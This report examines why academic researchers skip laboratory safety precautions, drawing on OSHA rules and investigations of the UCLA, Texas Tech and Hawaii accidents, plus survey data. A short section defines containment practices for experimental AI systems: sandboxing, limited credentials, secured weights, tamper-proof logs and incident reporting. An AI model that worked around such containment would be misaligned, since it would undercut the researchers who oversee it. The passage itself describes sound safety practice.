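# Why Researchers Skip Safety Precautions, and What Changed Behaviour in Academic Laboratories

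## What precautions does a laboratory expect, and who enforces them?

Laboratory safety consists of the rules, equipment and habits that protect people who work with hazardous chemicals, organisms and machines, and anyone nearby. Chemical companies treat it as a normal part of running a workplace. Its place in universities is less settled, but it drew much more attention there after two accidents. A 2008 fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) killed a research associate, and a graduate student lost three fingers in a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) examined the explosion in a case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*. The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but it has no power to regulate.

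Academic chemists and biologists have long agreed that safety matters but skipped precautions that are routine in industry. This may be partly because of how universities divide responsibility for those precautions.

### The main precautions

Safety specialists rank precautions by how much each one depends on people doing the right thing at the right moment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces US workplace safety rules, includes a version of this ranking in its advice, *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013). The ranking's premise is that removing a hazard works better than relying on employees to reduce their own exposure.

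A chemist should therefore ask first whether a less hazardous material, or a smaller amount, would do. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of safety in academic chemistry, describes undergraduate courses that now use tiny quantities and a short list of reagents. The Council warns that students may then reach a research laboratory with little feel for risk. Substitution is also harder in research. Someone who studies explosives can make smaller amounts but cannot use an inert material instead.

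Engineering controls come next, and they put a physical barrier between the worker and the hazard. The most familiar is the fume hood, a cabinet with a sliding front window (the sash) and a fan that pulls air inward and carries vapours out through a duct. Only the user's hands and arms go inside. A glove box is a sealed chamber with gloves built into its wall. Equipment like this keeps working when the user is tired or distracted, but a hood protects badly when its sash is wide open.

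Written procedures depend more on people. A standard operating procedure (SOP) describes in writing how to do a hazardous task safely. Some laboratories add an approval step, so that a student has to consult someone before, for example, making ten times the usual amount of a compound. OSHA advises extra review of such scale-ups, partly because a large batch loses heat more slowly than a small one, and a reaction that was easy to control in a test tube can overheat uncontrollably in a flask.

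Training is meant to help researchers remember and follow the procedures. The National Research Council found that many academic researchers' only formal safety training is a generic course, often online, and a written test. The Council would prefer trainees to clean up a mock spill, or inspect an apparatus and judge whether it is ready to run.

Personal protective equipment (PPE) means the lab coats, eye protection, gloves and other gear that people wear against hazards. OSHA advises safety glasses with side shields as a minimum for all laboratory work, and splash goggles for jobs such as handling potentially explosive compounds. PPE is at the bottom of the ranking because, as the CSB explains, it depends on the wearer choosing the right item and putting it on every time. PPE use is a convenient measure of behaviour because it is easy to observe and to ask about in a questionnaire, but a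 laboratory where everyone wears goggles may still have no written procedures.

Reporting accidents and near misses protects the next person. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a flask shattering in a hood while nobody is standing there. Companies collect these reports to compare performance and decide which safeguards to strengthen, according to *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, an American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) article about the University of Virginia's chemical engineering department. Universities had no national equivalent when the CSB looked in 2011. The CSB had itself gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents that had occurred since 2001.

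### Who is responsible in a university

Students and postdoctoral researchers run most of the experiments, so they usually have the last chance to take a precaution. They work under a principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, who wins the research group's funding and directs its students and staff. OSHA's advisory appendix gives the PI overall responsibility for chemical hygiene in the laboratory. The PI should review procedures before assigning them, inspect the laboratory regularly, wear PPE as an example to others, and let only trained and authorised people handle hazardous chemicals. In practice, PIs spend much of their time on grants and administration. The National Research Council found that they hand daily oversight to senior students and postdocs, often without giving them the instruction or authority to do it. Some PIs do not know how to perform the newer techniques their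 groups use.

In OSHA's scheme, the department chair meets PIs after a bad inspection and makes sure they fix the problem. But a chair is generally a senior professor who takes the job for three to five years while still running a research group, and then rejoins the colleagues they supervised. The Council thinks this makes chairs reluctant to start a quarrel.

A university's environmental health and safety (EHS) office trains researchers, inspects laboratories and advises on hazards. Students who hear about safety only from its staff may reasonably conclude that safety is the staff's job. The office may also have little power. Before the explosion at Texas Tech, the EHS office there could not shut down a laboratory, and its staff saw themselves as consultants. Its inspectors often found violations that nobody corrected. The office reported to the vice president for administration and finance,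 who had no direct authority over professors. After the explosion, Texas Tech moved it under the vice president for research. By 2014, a small but growing number of universities had made a similar change.

Final responsibility rests with the president or chancellor. Below that level, several units may share the safety programme without a common superior, and the deans who oversee promotion may know laboratories mainly through requests for money. Some universities don't even have a list of the PIs and laboratory supervisors they rely on. When Faulconer, Dixon and colleagues (2020) wanted to survey these people at one private university for *Surveying the Safety Culture of Academic Laboratories*, they found no list at any level and had to ask 42 chairs and administrators for names, which produced 52. Only eight people replied, too few for the survey's percentages to mean much, but the low response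 doesn't affect the finding that the university had no list.

Funders outside the university seldom use their influence over laboratory safety. Most granting agencies want evidence that an institution has a safety programme, but they do not ask about the risks of the particular experiment they fund. The Department of Homeland Security funded the explosives research at Texas Tech under an agreement that set specific conditions on human and animal subjects but had only one general clause on researcher safety, which left the matter to the university. The Department added detailed safety conditions after the accident.

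An industrial laboratory has a single line of management. The company funds the research centrally, and each manager has authority over the level below and answers to the level above, on safety and everything else. The National Research Council compares a PI to the owner of a small business, who looks after every function of the firm and has no boss to answer to about safety. It compares university leaders to a mayor, who can send inspectors but does not run the shops. AIChE's article adds that academic researchers often work alone, at small scale, and leave when their degree or project ends, taking what they have learned with them. Because the Council drew partly on testimony and its members' own experience, its account is good evidence of who has authority over whom, but weaker evidence of how often that authority fails.

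### The Laboratory Standard

The main federal rule is OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (29 CFR 1910.1450), usually called the Laboratory Standard, which took effect in May 1990. Until then, OSHA had controlled toxic chemicals through rules for particular substances and through permissible exposure limits, which cap a worker's exposure. Those rules suited factories, where people handle large quantities of a few chemicals in repetitive processes. Laboratories use small amounts of many chemicals and change their procedures constantly. The American Chemical Society helped persuade OSHA that laboratories needed different treatment.

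OSHA's *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories; Chemical Hygiene Plan* (1990) kept the exposure limits and let each employer work out how to meet them. The employer writes a Chemical Hygiene Plan, which must contain standard operating procedures, criteria for choosing controls, measures to keep fume hoods working, provisions for training and medical care, and a list of operations that need prior approval. The plan must also name a chemical hygiene officer, and the employer must review it every year. Employers must keep records of exposure measurements and medical consultations, but the standard has no provision for recording near misses.

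Some professors disliked even this flexible version. Mark Hermodson, head of biochemistry at Purdue University, complained to his congressman in 1991 that the rules were "particularly obnoxious" and could take up a tenth or more of the faculty's time. He counted three serious accidents in his department in ten years, and the worst injury was some scratches. OSHA (1991) replied that a department with such a record probably had good practices already and should not find compliance difficult.

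The standard grew out of rules on toxic exposure, so it has few provisions on fire and explosion. A chemical counts as "hazardous" under it only if it is a health hazard (a poison, a carcinogen, something corrosive to skin) or a simple asphyxiant. Explosives, flammable liquids and substances that ignite in air, such as the t-butyl lithium in the UCLA fire, are classed separately as "physical hazards", a term that matters only in the paragraph on training. Many solvents are both toxic and flammable, but the employer's plan has to protect people only from the toxicity. OSHA knew in 1990 that the plan would not cover every danger and expected training and its other safety regulations to cover the rest. Those regulations still apply, since the Laboratory Standard replaces only the rules on toxic substances. In the CSB's view, however, the standard fails to require anyone to evaluate the physical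 hazards of an experiment beforehand. Universities that used the standard as a template copied the omission. Texas Tech's plan called for written procedures for carcinogens and for chemicals that cause mutations or birth defects, but not for explosive chemicals.

Guidance has improved since then. OSHA's 2013 appendix recommends assessing flammable, explosive and reactive hazards before work starts, and by August 2015 the American Chemical Society had published a guide to evaluating hazards in research laboratories. In its *Status Change Summary* (2015), the CSB judged that the guide exceeded what it had asked for. Both the appendix and the guide are voluntary, and physical hazards remain outside the standard's definition of a hazardous chemical.

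### Who falls outside it

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which gives OSHA its powers, excludes "any State or political subdivision of a State" from its definition of an employer (Congressional Research Service, 2020), and so excludes state universities. When a safety officer at the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point asked about training rules for a lifting platform, OSHA (2006) replied that its standards did not apply to the university's employees.

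States can fill the gap by running their own programmes with OSHA's approval. OSHA's *State Plans Frequently Asked Questions* lists 21 states whose plans cover public and private employers and six more whose plans cover only state and local government workers. The other 23 states, including Texas and Wisconsin, have no approved plan, which matches the count in Insurance Journal (2022). A state without an approved plan may still have its own rules. Wisconsin enforces the 2010 version of OSHA's standards alongside its own code for public employees, according to Wisconsin DSPS's *Frequently Asked Questions Industrial Hygiene* (2018). Elsewhere, a public university may adopt the Laboratory Standard voluntarily, as Texas Tech did in 1997, but no federal inspector checks that it complies.

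Students are a separate problem because the Act protects only employees. OSHA (1999) concluded that its rules did not cover unpaid students in hospitals. By the same test, the Act would cover a paid doctoral student in a university laboratory but not an unpaid undergraduate at the next bench. Even specialists get confused. On a chemical safety mailing list, a laboratory manager at the University of Texas at Dallas wrote that students were not covered, and Klane (2025) had to explain that paid graduate students typically count as employees. The manager was probably right about that campus, but only because the Act does not cover employees of public universities in Texas.

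In Campus Safety Magazine's *CSB Suggests New Safety Guidelines for Academic Labs*, a CSB investigator called academic laboratories "unregulated" compared with industry. This is nearly true for unpaid students and for public universities in states without their own rules, but it is an overstatement for private universities and for public ones in states with an approved plan.

### Containment, in biology and in AI research

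Containment means the physical, technical and procedural barriers that keep a hazard inside the place where people study it. Unlike goggles, which protect only the wearer, containment also protects people outside the room. In chemistry, the Laboratory Standard has employers consider "containment devices such as fume hoods or glove boxes" for carcinogens and acute poisons. Biologists use four biosafety levels, each with stricter containment rules than the last. Level 1 covers microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, which researchers handle on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that might create splashes or aerosols. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires air to flow into the laboratory from the corridor. Level 4 is for agents like Ebola virus, which researchers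 handle in air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets.

AI researchers work with a different sort of hazard, a program that may be able to run code, browse the web and use any accounts it has access to. A containment norm in AI research is a shared expectation that researchers limit what an experimental AI system can reach, and who can reach it, in proportion to its risk. Five practices count as containment. Researchers run the system in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems, and give it only the passwords and network connections the experiment needs. They secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it anywhere. They log what the system does in a record it cannot alter, and they report incidents and near misses to people who can act on them. As with biosafety levels, the precautions depend on the risk,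 so a small program that sorts photographs may need none of them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not count, because it changes the system's behaviour without putting a barrier around it. One team's private precaution is not a norm unless other researchers expect the same of each other.

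## What did investigators find behind serious chemistry accidents?

Investigators have reconstructed three university accidents in enough detail to trace which precautions were missing and who knew they were missing. A state investigator examined the UCLA accident to prepare a possible criminal case, the CSB investigated the one at Texas Tech to find lessons for other universities, and the University of Hawaii hired a team from the University of California to explain an explosion in Hawaii's laboratory.

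### UCLA, December 2008

Sheharbano Sangji was 22 and had finished a chemistry degree that spring when she joined UCLA as a research associate on 13 October 2008. She had spent the summer at a chemical company, which supervised her closely and gave her no independent laboratory work because she had so little experience. Her principal investigator at UCLA was Patrick Harran, an organic chemist who had moved there in July. Four days after she started, he assigned her a reaction that began with tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air.

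The fullest account of what followed is Baudendistel's *Investigation Report* (2009). Brian Baudendistel worked for the California Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the state, including at public universities. He was considering a charge of involuntary manslaughter, so he focused on what Harran and the university had known and failed to do. He questioned Harran's researchers under oath, with a lawyer for UCLA present. Their testimony about everyday habits is fairly believable because they had little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

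Chemists have to move tert-butyllithium from its bottle to a flask without letting air touch it. A technical bulletin from the supplier, Sigma-Aldrich, described a way to do this with a syringe. The user clamps the bottle upright in a fume hood and pushes a needle one to two feet long through the rubber seal. Nitrogen fed into the bottle at slight pressure pushes the liquid into the syringe and moves the plunger back. Pulling the plunger by hand tends to cause leaks and gas bubbles. The user should make only one transfer with each syringe, because residue can jam it. The syringe should hold at least twice the volume needed, so that the plunger never comes near the end of the barrel. For larger amounts, chemists prefer a cannula, a tube with a needle at each end that joins the bottle directly to the flask. *Learning From UCLA*, Kemsley's article in Chemical & Engineering News, pictures the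 recommended set-up with a glass syringe.

On 29 December Sangji repeated her October reaction at three times the scale, working unsupervised. She needed about 160 ml of tert-butyllithium and planned to draw it in three portions of roughly 53 ml, using a 60 ml plastic syringe. Her needle, about two inches long, could not reach the liquid in an upright bottle, so she had to tilt the bottle or lay it on its side and pull the plunger herself. Other apparatus crowded the hood, so she worked near its front edge. The plunger came out of the barrel, and the liquid spilled over her hands and torso and ignited. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat.

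The laboratory had an emergency shower, but Sangji ran away from it, towards the exit. A postdoctoral researcher, Wei Feng Chen, wrapped his lab coat around her. The coat caught fire too, so he dropped it and poured water on her from a sink. She died 18 days later.

Accounts of her injuries differ. Baudendistel recorded second- and third-degree burns over about 43% of her body. Chemistry World's *Regulators find deficiencies in university's safety procedures, training and recordkeeping* gave the same percentage but described all the burns as third-degree, and Claims Journal (2012) rounded the area up to nearly half. The investigator's figure is preferable. It is unclear whether hexane, a flammable solvent, also spilled on her clothes. Sangji told fire investigators that it had, but her reaction did not use hexane and Baudendistel found no sign of an open container near the hood.

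Harran at first told safety officials that his group followed the Sigma-Aldrich bulletin. He later admitted that the bulletin was only a "general reference" and that researchers learned the technique from one another. He had never discussed the risks of tert-butyllithium with Sangji. He believed that a postdoctoral researcher, Paul Hurley, had trained her, but he had not checked.

Hurley thought he had probably helped Sangji but could not remember doing so. He may never have read the bulletin. He had learned by watching others during his doctorate, and he routinely filled a syringe to capacity, pulled the plunger by hand and left the bottle unclamped. When the plunger stuck, in about one transfer in twenty, he pulled a little harder. Most of his transfers were a millilitre or less, and he estimated that he had gone above 10 ml only five or ten times. Sangji made many of the same mistakes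 on the day of the fire, so Baudendistel inferred that Hurley had given her some guidance in October. If so, she was trained in a technique that ignored much of the supplier's advice and that Hurley trusted because he had used it so often. Hurley left for a job in Canada in November.

UCLA ran a two-hour safety session for new graduate students, but Sangji was an employee and received no general safety training. The university also delegated much of the responsibility for safety to PIs without requiring them to take any training.

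Her missing lab coat was not unusual. One graduate student in the group testified that he went without a coat "pretty much every day" and that Harran saw this and said nothing. Harran said he encouraged people to wear coats, and two postdoctoral researchers did wear them regularly. Hurley said that some people wore coats and some didn't in all the academic laboratories he had known. The exception he gave was "my current job", which was at a pharmaceutical company.

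On 30 October, two months before the fire, Michael Wheatley, an inspector from UCLA's EHS office, saw three people in Harran's laboratories, none of them in a lab coat. He wrote in his report that researchers must wear one when handling hazardous materials. PIs usually had 30 days to correct a violation, but Harran asked to wait until his group moved from temporary to permanent rooms, and Wheatley agreed. The group had not yet moved when Sangji's clothes caught fire. The student who accompanied Wheatley came away believing that coats were optional. Wheatley remembered telling him they were required, but conceded that university policy at the time only recommended them.

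The EHS office had known for years that researchers across the university worked without PPE. William Peck, who managed its laboratory inspections, tallied the most common violations in 2000 and sent the chemistry department a newsletter about them. About four years later he tallied them again and found the same problems. The office did not add inspections. When a PI ignored a report, the inspector's main option was to write another. Peck believed that his office could not enforce its findings. Its director, James Gibson, believed that inspectors could close a laboratory over a serious problem, but he could not recall this ever happening.

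Two graduate students had also been injured in earlier accidents. In November 2007, ethanol splashed on one of them and a Bunsen burner ignited it. His polyester shirt melted and burned his chest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*. Peck recalled that the student's PI had dismissed the fire as very minor. A week before Sangji's accident, a reaction exploded in another laboratory in her building and threw glass, hot oil and chemicals at the other student, who was not wearing goggles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*. Baudendistel describes both incidents as unreported, although the EHS office had investigated them.

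Cal/OSHA cited UCLA for failing to train its staff, keep training records, correct known hazards promptly and require suitable clothing. The fine was $31,875, and UCLA decided not to appeal, according to the Daily Bruin (2009). Prosecutors later brought felony charges against Harran and the university.

It is unclear how much a lab coat would have helped. Harran considered an ordinary cotton coat sufficient, but Chen's coat burned when he tried to smother the flames with it. Kemsley's article shows a chemist at Dow Chemical in a flame-resistant coat, which is better suited to this reagent. No coat would have prevented the spill, which resulted from the overfilled syringe, the short needle and the pull on the plunger.

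### Texas Tech, January 2010

The CSB had to reconstruct the Texas Tech explosion mainly from interviews because the students' notebooks had no dates and did not always record the amounts they used. The research group was making new explosive compounds and measuring their properties to help the government detect such materials. The injured student was in his fifth year and had been on the project for about a year. He had never worked with explosives before joining the project, and he prepared by reading the literature on similar compounds.

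The two PIs who ran the work had limited students to making 100 milligrams of any compound. They told some of the students, assuming that senior students would tell the newer ones, but nobody wrote the limit down. None of the students whom the CSB interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 or 300 milligrams.

In December 2009 the fifth-year student and a first-year student he was mentoring began making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate, in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. Each test used up some of the compound. In the drop hammer test, a weight falls on a sample to show how easily an impact sets it off, and each drop takes 15 to 20 milligrams. A full set of tests would need several batches, which might not be identical, so the students made one large batch instead. Nobody weighed it, but the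 CSB estimates that it was about 10 grams, roughly a hundred times the limit. The students didn't ask the PIs, and no laboratory, department or university rule required them to.

The students had noticed that small amounts of the compound did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and they assumed the same would be true of a large amount. On 7 January the older student found clumps in the product, put about half of it in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He wore goggles for this, then took them off and walked away. When he came back, he stirred the mixture once more without goggles, and it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured one eye.

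Lab members told the CSB that they decided for themselves when to wear goggles, based on how dangerous a task seemed. Several relied on ordinary prescription glasses, which have no side shields and do not resist impact. The PIs made similar choices in front of their students.

The same research groups had two close calls about three years earlier. In one, a student's reaction gave off nitrogen with loud bangs. On another student's advice, she took the reaction out of its ice bath, but the noise got worse and she ran. The laboratory concluded that a student should stay nearby to brief the emergency services. Nobody seems to have asked why she had started the reaction without a plan for the worst case, or why she had turned to another student for help rather than a PI.

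In the second incident, which resembled the later 2010 accident, a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The PI discovered the mistake at a group meeting by asking how much there was, and immediately divided the material into smaller, safer portions. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen. The CSB suggests that a written procedure on the dangers of scaling up might have made the later accident less likely. That may be true for newcomers, but this student had already seen the danger demonstrated, and it did not stop him. Requiring him to get a PI's approval for a larger batch would probably have done more to prevent the accident than another warning.

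After the accident, a safety board for the whole research programme recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, about a tenth of what the student's mortar had held. The board took the figure from the US Navy, which had concluded that an explosion of that size could injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's PIs chose a stricter limit of 50 milligrams and this time recorded it with a university committee.

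Some principal investigators (PIs) at Texas Tech resented inspections by the environmental health and safety office, even though the office had no power to close a laboratory. They thought inspectors who reported violations to the department chair were "building a case" against them. They also said they could not "babysit" their students. The PIs on the explosives project knew that the university had a Chemical Hygiene Plan but had not read all of it.

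### The Swiss cheese model

The CSB organised these findings with a model from the psychologist James Reason. He pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and a person, with holes where it can fail. When a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it. An accident happens when the holes line up and the hazard passes through every slice.

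At Texas Tech, the last safeguard before the explosion was the student's own judgement about batch size and goggles. The PIs had not written down their limit on batch size or asked for a formal hazard evaluation. The department did not require its graduate students to take safety training, and the university had no way to make PIs act on inspections. Outside the university, the CSB found gaps in the funder's conditions and in OSHA's Laboratory Standard. It also found that no professional body had yet published thorough guidance on evaluating hazards in research laboratories.

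The model is useful because it discourages investigators from stopping at the person who made the last mistake. Blaming the student would at best stop him from repeating it, whereas a rule about scale-ups applies to everyone who comes after him. But the CSB points out that its version doesn't show how much each hole matters or how reliable each slice is. Some of the gaps it lists may have contributed nothing. For example, most of Texas Tech's chemistry graduate students, including the injured one, had not taken the university's general safety class. The CSB thinks the class would probably not have prevented the explosion, but counted the omission as a sign of poor management. A long list of holes is weaker evidence than it appears, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find signs like that in almost any university.

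The White House has proposed closing the CSB, but Congress funded it through September 2026. Its work after that depends on future budget decisions.

### University of Hawaii, March 2016

The Hawaii laboratory studied bacteria that live on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide and produce a raw material for plastics. For years its researchers had supplied the gases from separate cylinders and mixed them only briefly on the way to the bacteria. The unused gas escaped through a fume hood. Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast* identifies the injured researcher as Thea Ekins-Coward. She joined the laboratory in October 2015 to develop a closed system that would waste less gas.

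The original plan had one line for oxygen and another for hydrogen and carbon dioxide. She and her PI later decided it would be simpler to mix all three gases in advance and keep them under pressure in a 13-gallon (50-litre) steel tank. Merlic, Ngai and colleagues (2016), in *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion*, found no documented analysis of the risks of this change. Merlic, a UCLA chemist, led the team for the University of California Center for Laboratory Safety.

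The tank was an inexpensive model for compressed air. The manufacturer's instructions restricted it to dry air and prohibited flammable gases. A university technician who replaced two of its seals assumed that it would hold only air, and he said afterwards that he would have refused the job if he had known about the hydrogen. The researchers thought the arrangement was safe because they kept the pressure below the tank's limit of 140 pounds per square inch, but that limit covers only steady pressure, not an explosion of the gas inside.

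Hydrogen mixed with oxygen can burn at almost any proportion, up to 95% hydrogen. A spark of 0.02 millijoules can ignite it in air, and a person can't feel a spark weaker than about 1 millijoule. The researchers intended to use 70% hydrogen, 20% oxygen and 10% carbon dioxide, but they raised the share of oxygen as the bacteria consumed more. Merlic and colleagues state that the tank held 55% hydrogen, 38% oxygen and 7% carbon dioxide when it exploded, but their table gives almost exactly those figures for the previous filling and lists the final mixture as undetermined. The discrepancy affects their estimate of the blast's energy, about 70 grams of TNT, more than it affects their explanation, because every mixture the researchers had measured in the tank was explosive.

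Ekins-Coward had seen some of the danger in advance. She had trained in Britain, where written risk assessments are a normal part of planning an experiment. In notes for a meeting with her PI on 21 October 2015, she asked whether they should keep the oxygen below the explosive limit, and whether a mixture that was safe on a small scale would be safe on a larger one. She also asked about a flame-proof lab coat, written procedures and risk assessments. The investigators found no answers to these questions, and no similar questions in her later notes. The PI had shown concern for safety before he hired her by asking her about it in writing, which Merlic and colleagues regard as unusual.

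The university's EHS office inspected the laboratory in January 2016, when the tank was already there. The inspector worked from a checklist about chemical storage, fume hoods and paperwork, and noted only problems with documentation. Merlic and colleagues observe in a companion report on the university's safety programme that the inspector might have learned by talking to the researchers that they were storing a fuel and an oxidiser together.

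The next warnings were physical. Some weeks before the explosion, Ekins-Coward told her PI that she had felt electric shocks when she touched the tank and a smaller, one-gallon vessel that held a similar mixture. Neither was grounded. On 15 March she pressed the button on the small vessel's digital pressure gauge and heard a cracking sound inside the vessel, and the pressure dropped. When she opened it, she smelled burning and found the culture dishes cracked and singed. The gas had ignited, but too weakly to burst the steel vessel.

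She reported this to her PI, who strongly advised her not to use that vessel again. He apparently treated the vessel as the problem. She kept using the large tank, which had the same kind of gauge and held a similar mixture. On 16 March she filled the tank for the eleventh time and pressed the button on its gauge, and the tank exploded. She lost her right forearm. The blast also burned her face and temporarily deafened her. It did about $800,000 of damage to the laboratory, according to UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*.

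Investigators disagreed about what ignited the gas. The Honolulu Fire Department blamed a spark inside the gauge, which was not certified for use around flammable gases. Merlic's team tested an identical gauge and found no stray current. They then charged an engineer with static electricity and had him press the button. Nothing happened until he also touched the gauge's metal housing. They concluded that static electricity had passed between Ekins-Coward and the tank in the same way.

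This explanation is plausible but not certain. The team reached the site 13 days after the explosion, after other people had disturbed it. They could not interview Ekins-Coward, and the university's lawyers would not let them cut open the damaged parts. The humid air in the basement should also have made a large static charge unlikely, although a tiny one would have been enough. The decision to store the mixture at all matters more for prevention than exactly what ignited it. Merlic and colleagues list several other possible triggers, and they were surprised that the mixture had not exploded sooner.

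Ekins-Coward was not wearing PPE, but the investigators think it would not have prevented her worst injuries. They put more weight on a blast shield and grounding the equipment. In their companion report, they also describe safety weaknesses across the campus. Inspectors asked PIs to confirm that they had corrected violations but did not return to check. The committee that was supposed to enforce the Chemical Hygiene Plan had apparently not met in years, and the printed copy of the plan in the accident laboratory dated from 2003. Hawaii's workplace safety agency later cited the university for 15 violations, with fines of up to $115,500.

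### Failures common to the three accidents

| Failure | UCLA | Texas Tech | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up without a new look at the hazard | Three times the amount in her first reaction | About 10 g, against a limit of 100 mg | From a one-gallon vessel to a 13-gallon tank |
| No written procedure or risk analysis in use | The PI cited the supplier's bulletin, but the group did not follow it | No procedure for making explosives | No documented risk analysis for the tank |
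| Informal training for the specific hazard | Word of mouth from a postdoctoral researcher | The student's own reading | The PI taught her to mix gases in the small vessel |
| Missing PPE | No lab coat | No goggles at the moment of the explosion | None, though it would not have prevented the worst injuries |
| Little or no response to earlier warnings | Two injuries in other laboratories | Two incidents in the same research groups | Electric shocks, then a small explosion the day before |
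| Inspection without correction | Inspector found the missing coats and allowed a delay | Inspectors found violations that often persisted | Inspector did not ask about the tank |
| Weak enforcement by the EHS office | Its managers disagreed about whether they could close a laboratory | No power to close one | No return visits to check corrections |

The first row is the most informative. Each researcher was repeating something that had already worked on a smaller scale, and that success made the larger version feel routine. Scaling up also helped the research in every case, by providing more material, a uniform sample or a steadier supply of gas. None of the three universities had a step at which someone outside the experiment would ask what else changed with the quantity.

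The inspection row covers different problems. UCLA's inspector identified the missing precaution and wrote it down, but he had no firm deadline for correcting it. A better checklist would have added little there. In Hawaii, a firm deadline would not have helped, because the inspector never learned what was in the tank.

The similar findings are also less independent than they look in a table. Merlic and colleagues had read the CSB's report on Texas Tech and included its main lessons in their recommendations to Hawaii. Investigators who start with the same list of possible failures are likely to find many of the same ones.

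### What accident investigations leave unknown

All three investigations started with an accident and worked backwards, which is a good way to learn how it happened. The physical evidence links the overfilled syringe to the spill at UCLA, and the Navy's figure suggests that the Texas Tech student would not have lost his fingers if the batch had been within the 100-milligram limit. But investigators who visit only laboratories that have had accidents cannot tell how common the same failings are in other laboratories.

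Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 laboratories have no written procedures, and that written procedures make no difference to safety. About nine in ten accidents would still happen in laboratories without them, and investigators might well conclude that the missing procedures were a cause. To measure the effect of written procedures, they would need to compare accident rates in laboratories with and without them.

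Investigators could not compare laboratories that had accidents with those that didn't, because the CSB's list of 120 university incidents did not count the laboratories or hours of work in which nothing went wrong. Baudendistel found that UCLA's EHS office knew researchers in "virtually all" of the university's roughly 2,000 laboratories routinely worked without lab coats and other PPE. Sangji's missing coat helps explain how badly the fire injured her, but because going without one was so common, it can't explain why the fire broke out in Harran's laboratory rather than another.

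A clean record can mislead in the same way. The Hawaii researchers' tank exploded on its eleventh filling, and Hurley had given his syringe plungers an extra pull many times before. Each repetition without an accident probably made the practice seem safer, although the hazard had not changed.

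## How often do researchers take the precautions they endorse?

Most of what anyone knows about everyday precautions in laboratories comes from questionnaires, in which researchers describe their own habits.

### The 2012 international survey

The largest of these surveys ran for six weeks in the summer of 2012. The University of California Center for Laboratory Safety, founded after the UCLA fire, organised it with Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, which sells safety compliance software. About 2,400 scientists took part. Most worked at universities, and 62% were in the United States, according to Lab Manager's *Closing the Gap Between Industrial and Laboratory Safety Practices*.

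*Lab Safety Practices Fall Short of Perceived Safety* (2013), a BioRAFT press release published by Lab Manager, reports that 95% of the researchers surveyed considered safety very or quite important to them personally. About 86% believed their laboratory was a safe place to work, according to *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's own report. Yet just under half had been injured, and 30% had witnessed at least one injury that needed medical attention.

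These figures can be reconciled. The most common injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks, and someone who once cut a finger may reasonably call the laboratory safe. The 30% refers to witnesses, so ten colleagues who saw the same burn could all be counted.

In Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?*, BioRAFT's president, Nathan Watson, reported that 40% of respondents had received no safety training on the specific hazards they worked with. Over a third said people in their laboratory experimented alone every day. Among those with a supervisor, 40% said the supervisor did not regularly check whether they were working safely.

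Senior researchers described their laboratories as safer than junior researchers did. Watson found that 94% of senior researchers thought appropriate safety measures were in place, compared with 69% of students and postdocs. Only 26% of senior researchers said that people worked alone every day, compared with around 40% of junior ones. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could match professors with their own students, so some of the gap may reflect differences between laboratories. But junior researchers averaged 40 hours a week in the laboratory and senior ones 22, so the junior researchers probably knew more about what happened there.

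Nobody knows how well the respondents represent scientists in general. The organisers emailed people who had registered on Nature's website and asked research leaders to pass the survey on. Labcompare's *UC Center for Lab Safety, BioRAFT, and Nature Publishing Group Launch Survey* (2012) reports that they invited "tens of thousands" of researchers and also published an open link. The true response rate therefore can't be calculated, but even if they invited only 20,000 people, at most about 12% replied. People who care about safety or have a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

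The sponsors also had their own interests. BioRAFT sells a remedy for poor compliance and had received an investment from a sister company of Nature Publishing Group. The sponsors published overview figures in the UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Lab Safety 2012 Published Topline* but kept the raw data for their own analysis.

### Universities compared with government and industry

Imke Schröder of the Center for Laboratory Safety and her colleagues later compared the survey's US respondents by employer. UCLA's summary of their paper, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety*, gives the size of each group. The percentages below come from *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (2020), by psychologist Dana Ménard and chemist John Trant, both at the University of Windsor in Canada.

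| | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| Assess risk (probably on an official form) | 18% | 36% | 43% |

Only 120 respondents worked in industry, so chance alone could move that group's figures for coats and eye protection by six or seven points either way. That is unlikely to explain the gaps of over 20 points between industry and universities. Part of the difference may come from the kind of work each group does. Industrial chemists who could lose their jobs for working without goggles also have more reason to say they wear them, even in an anonymous survey.

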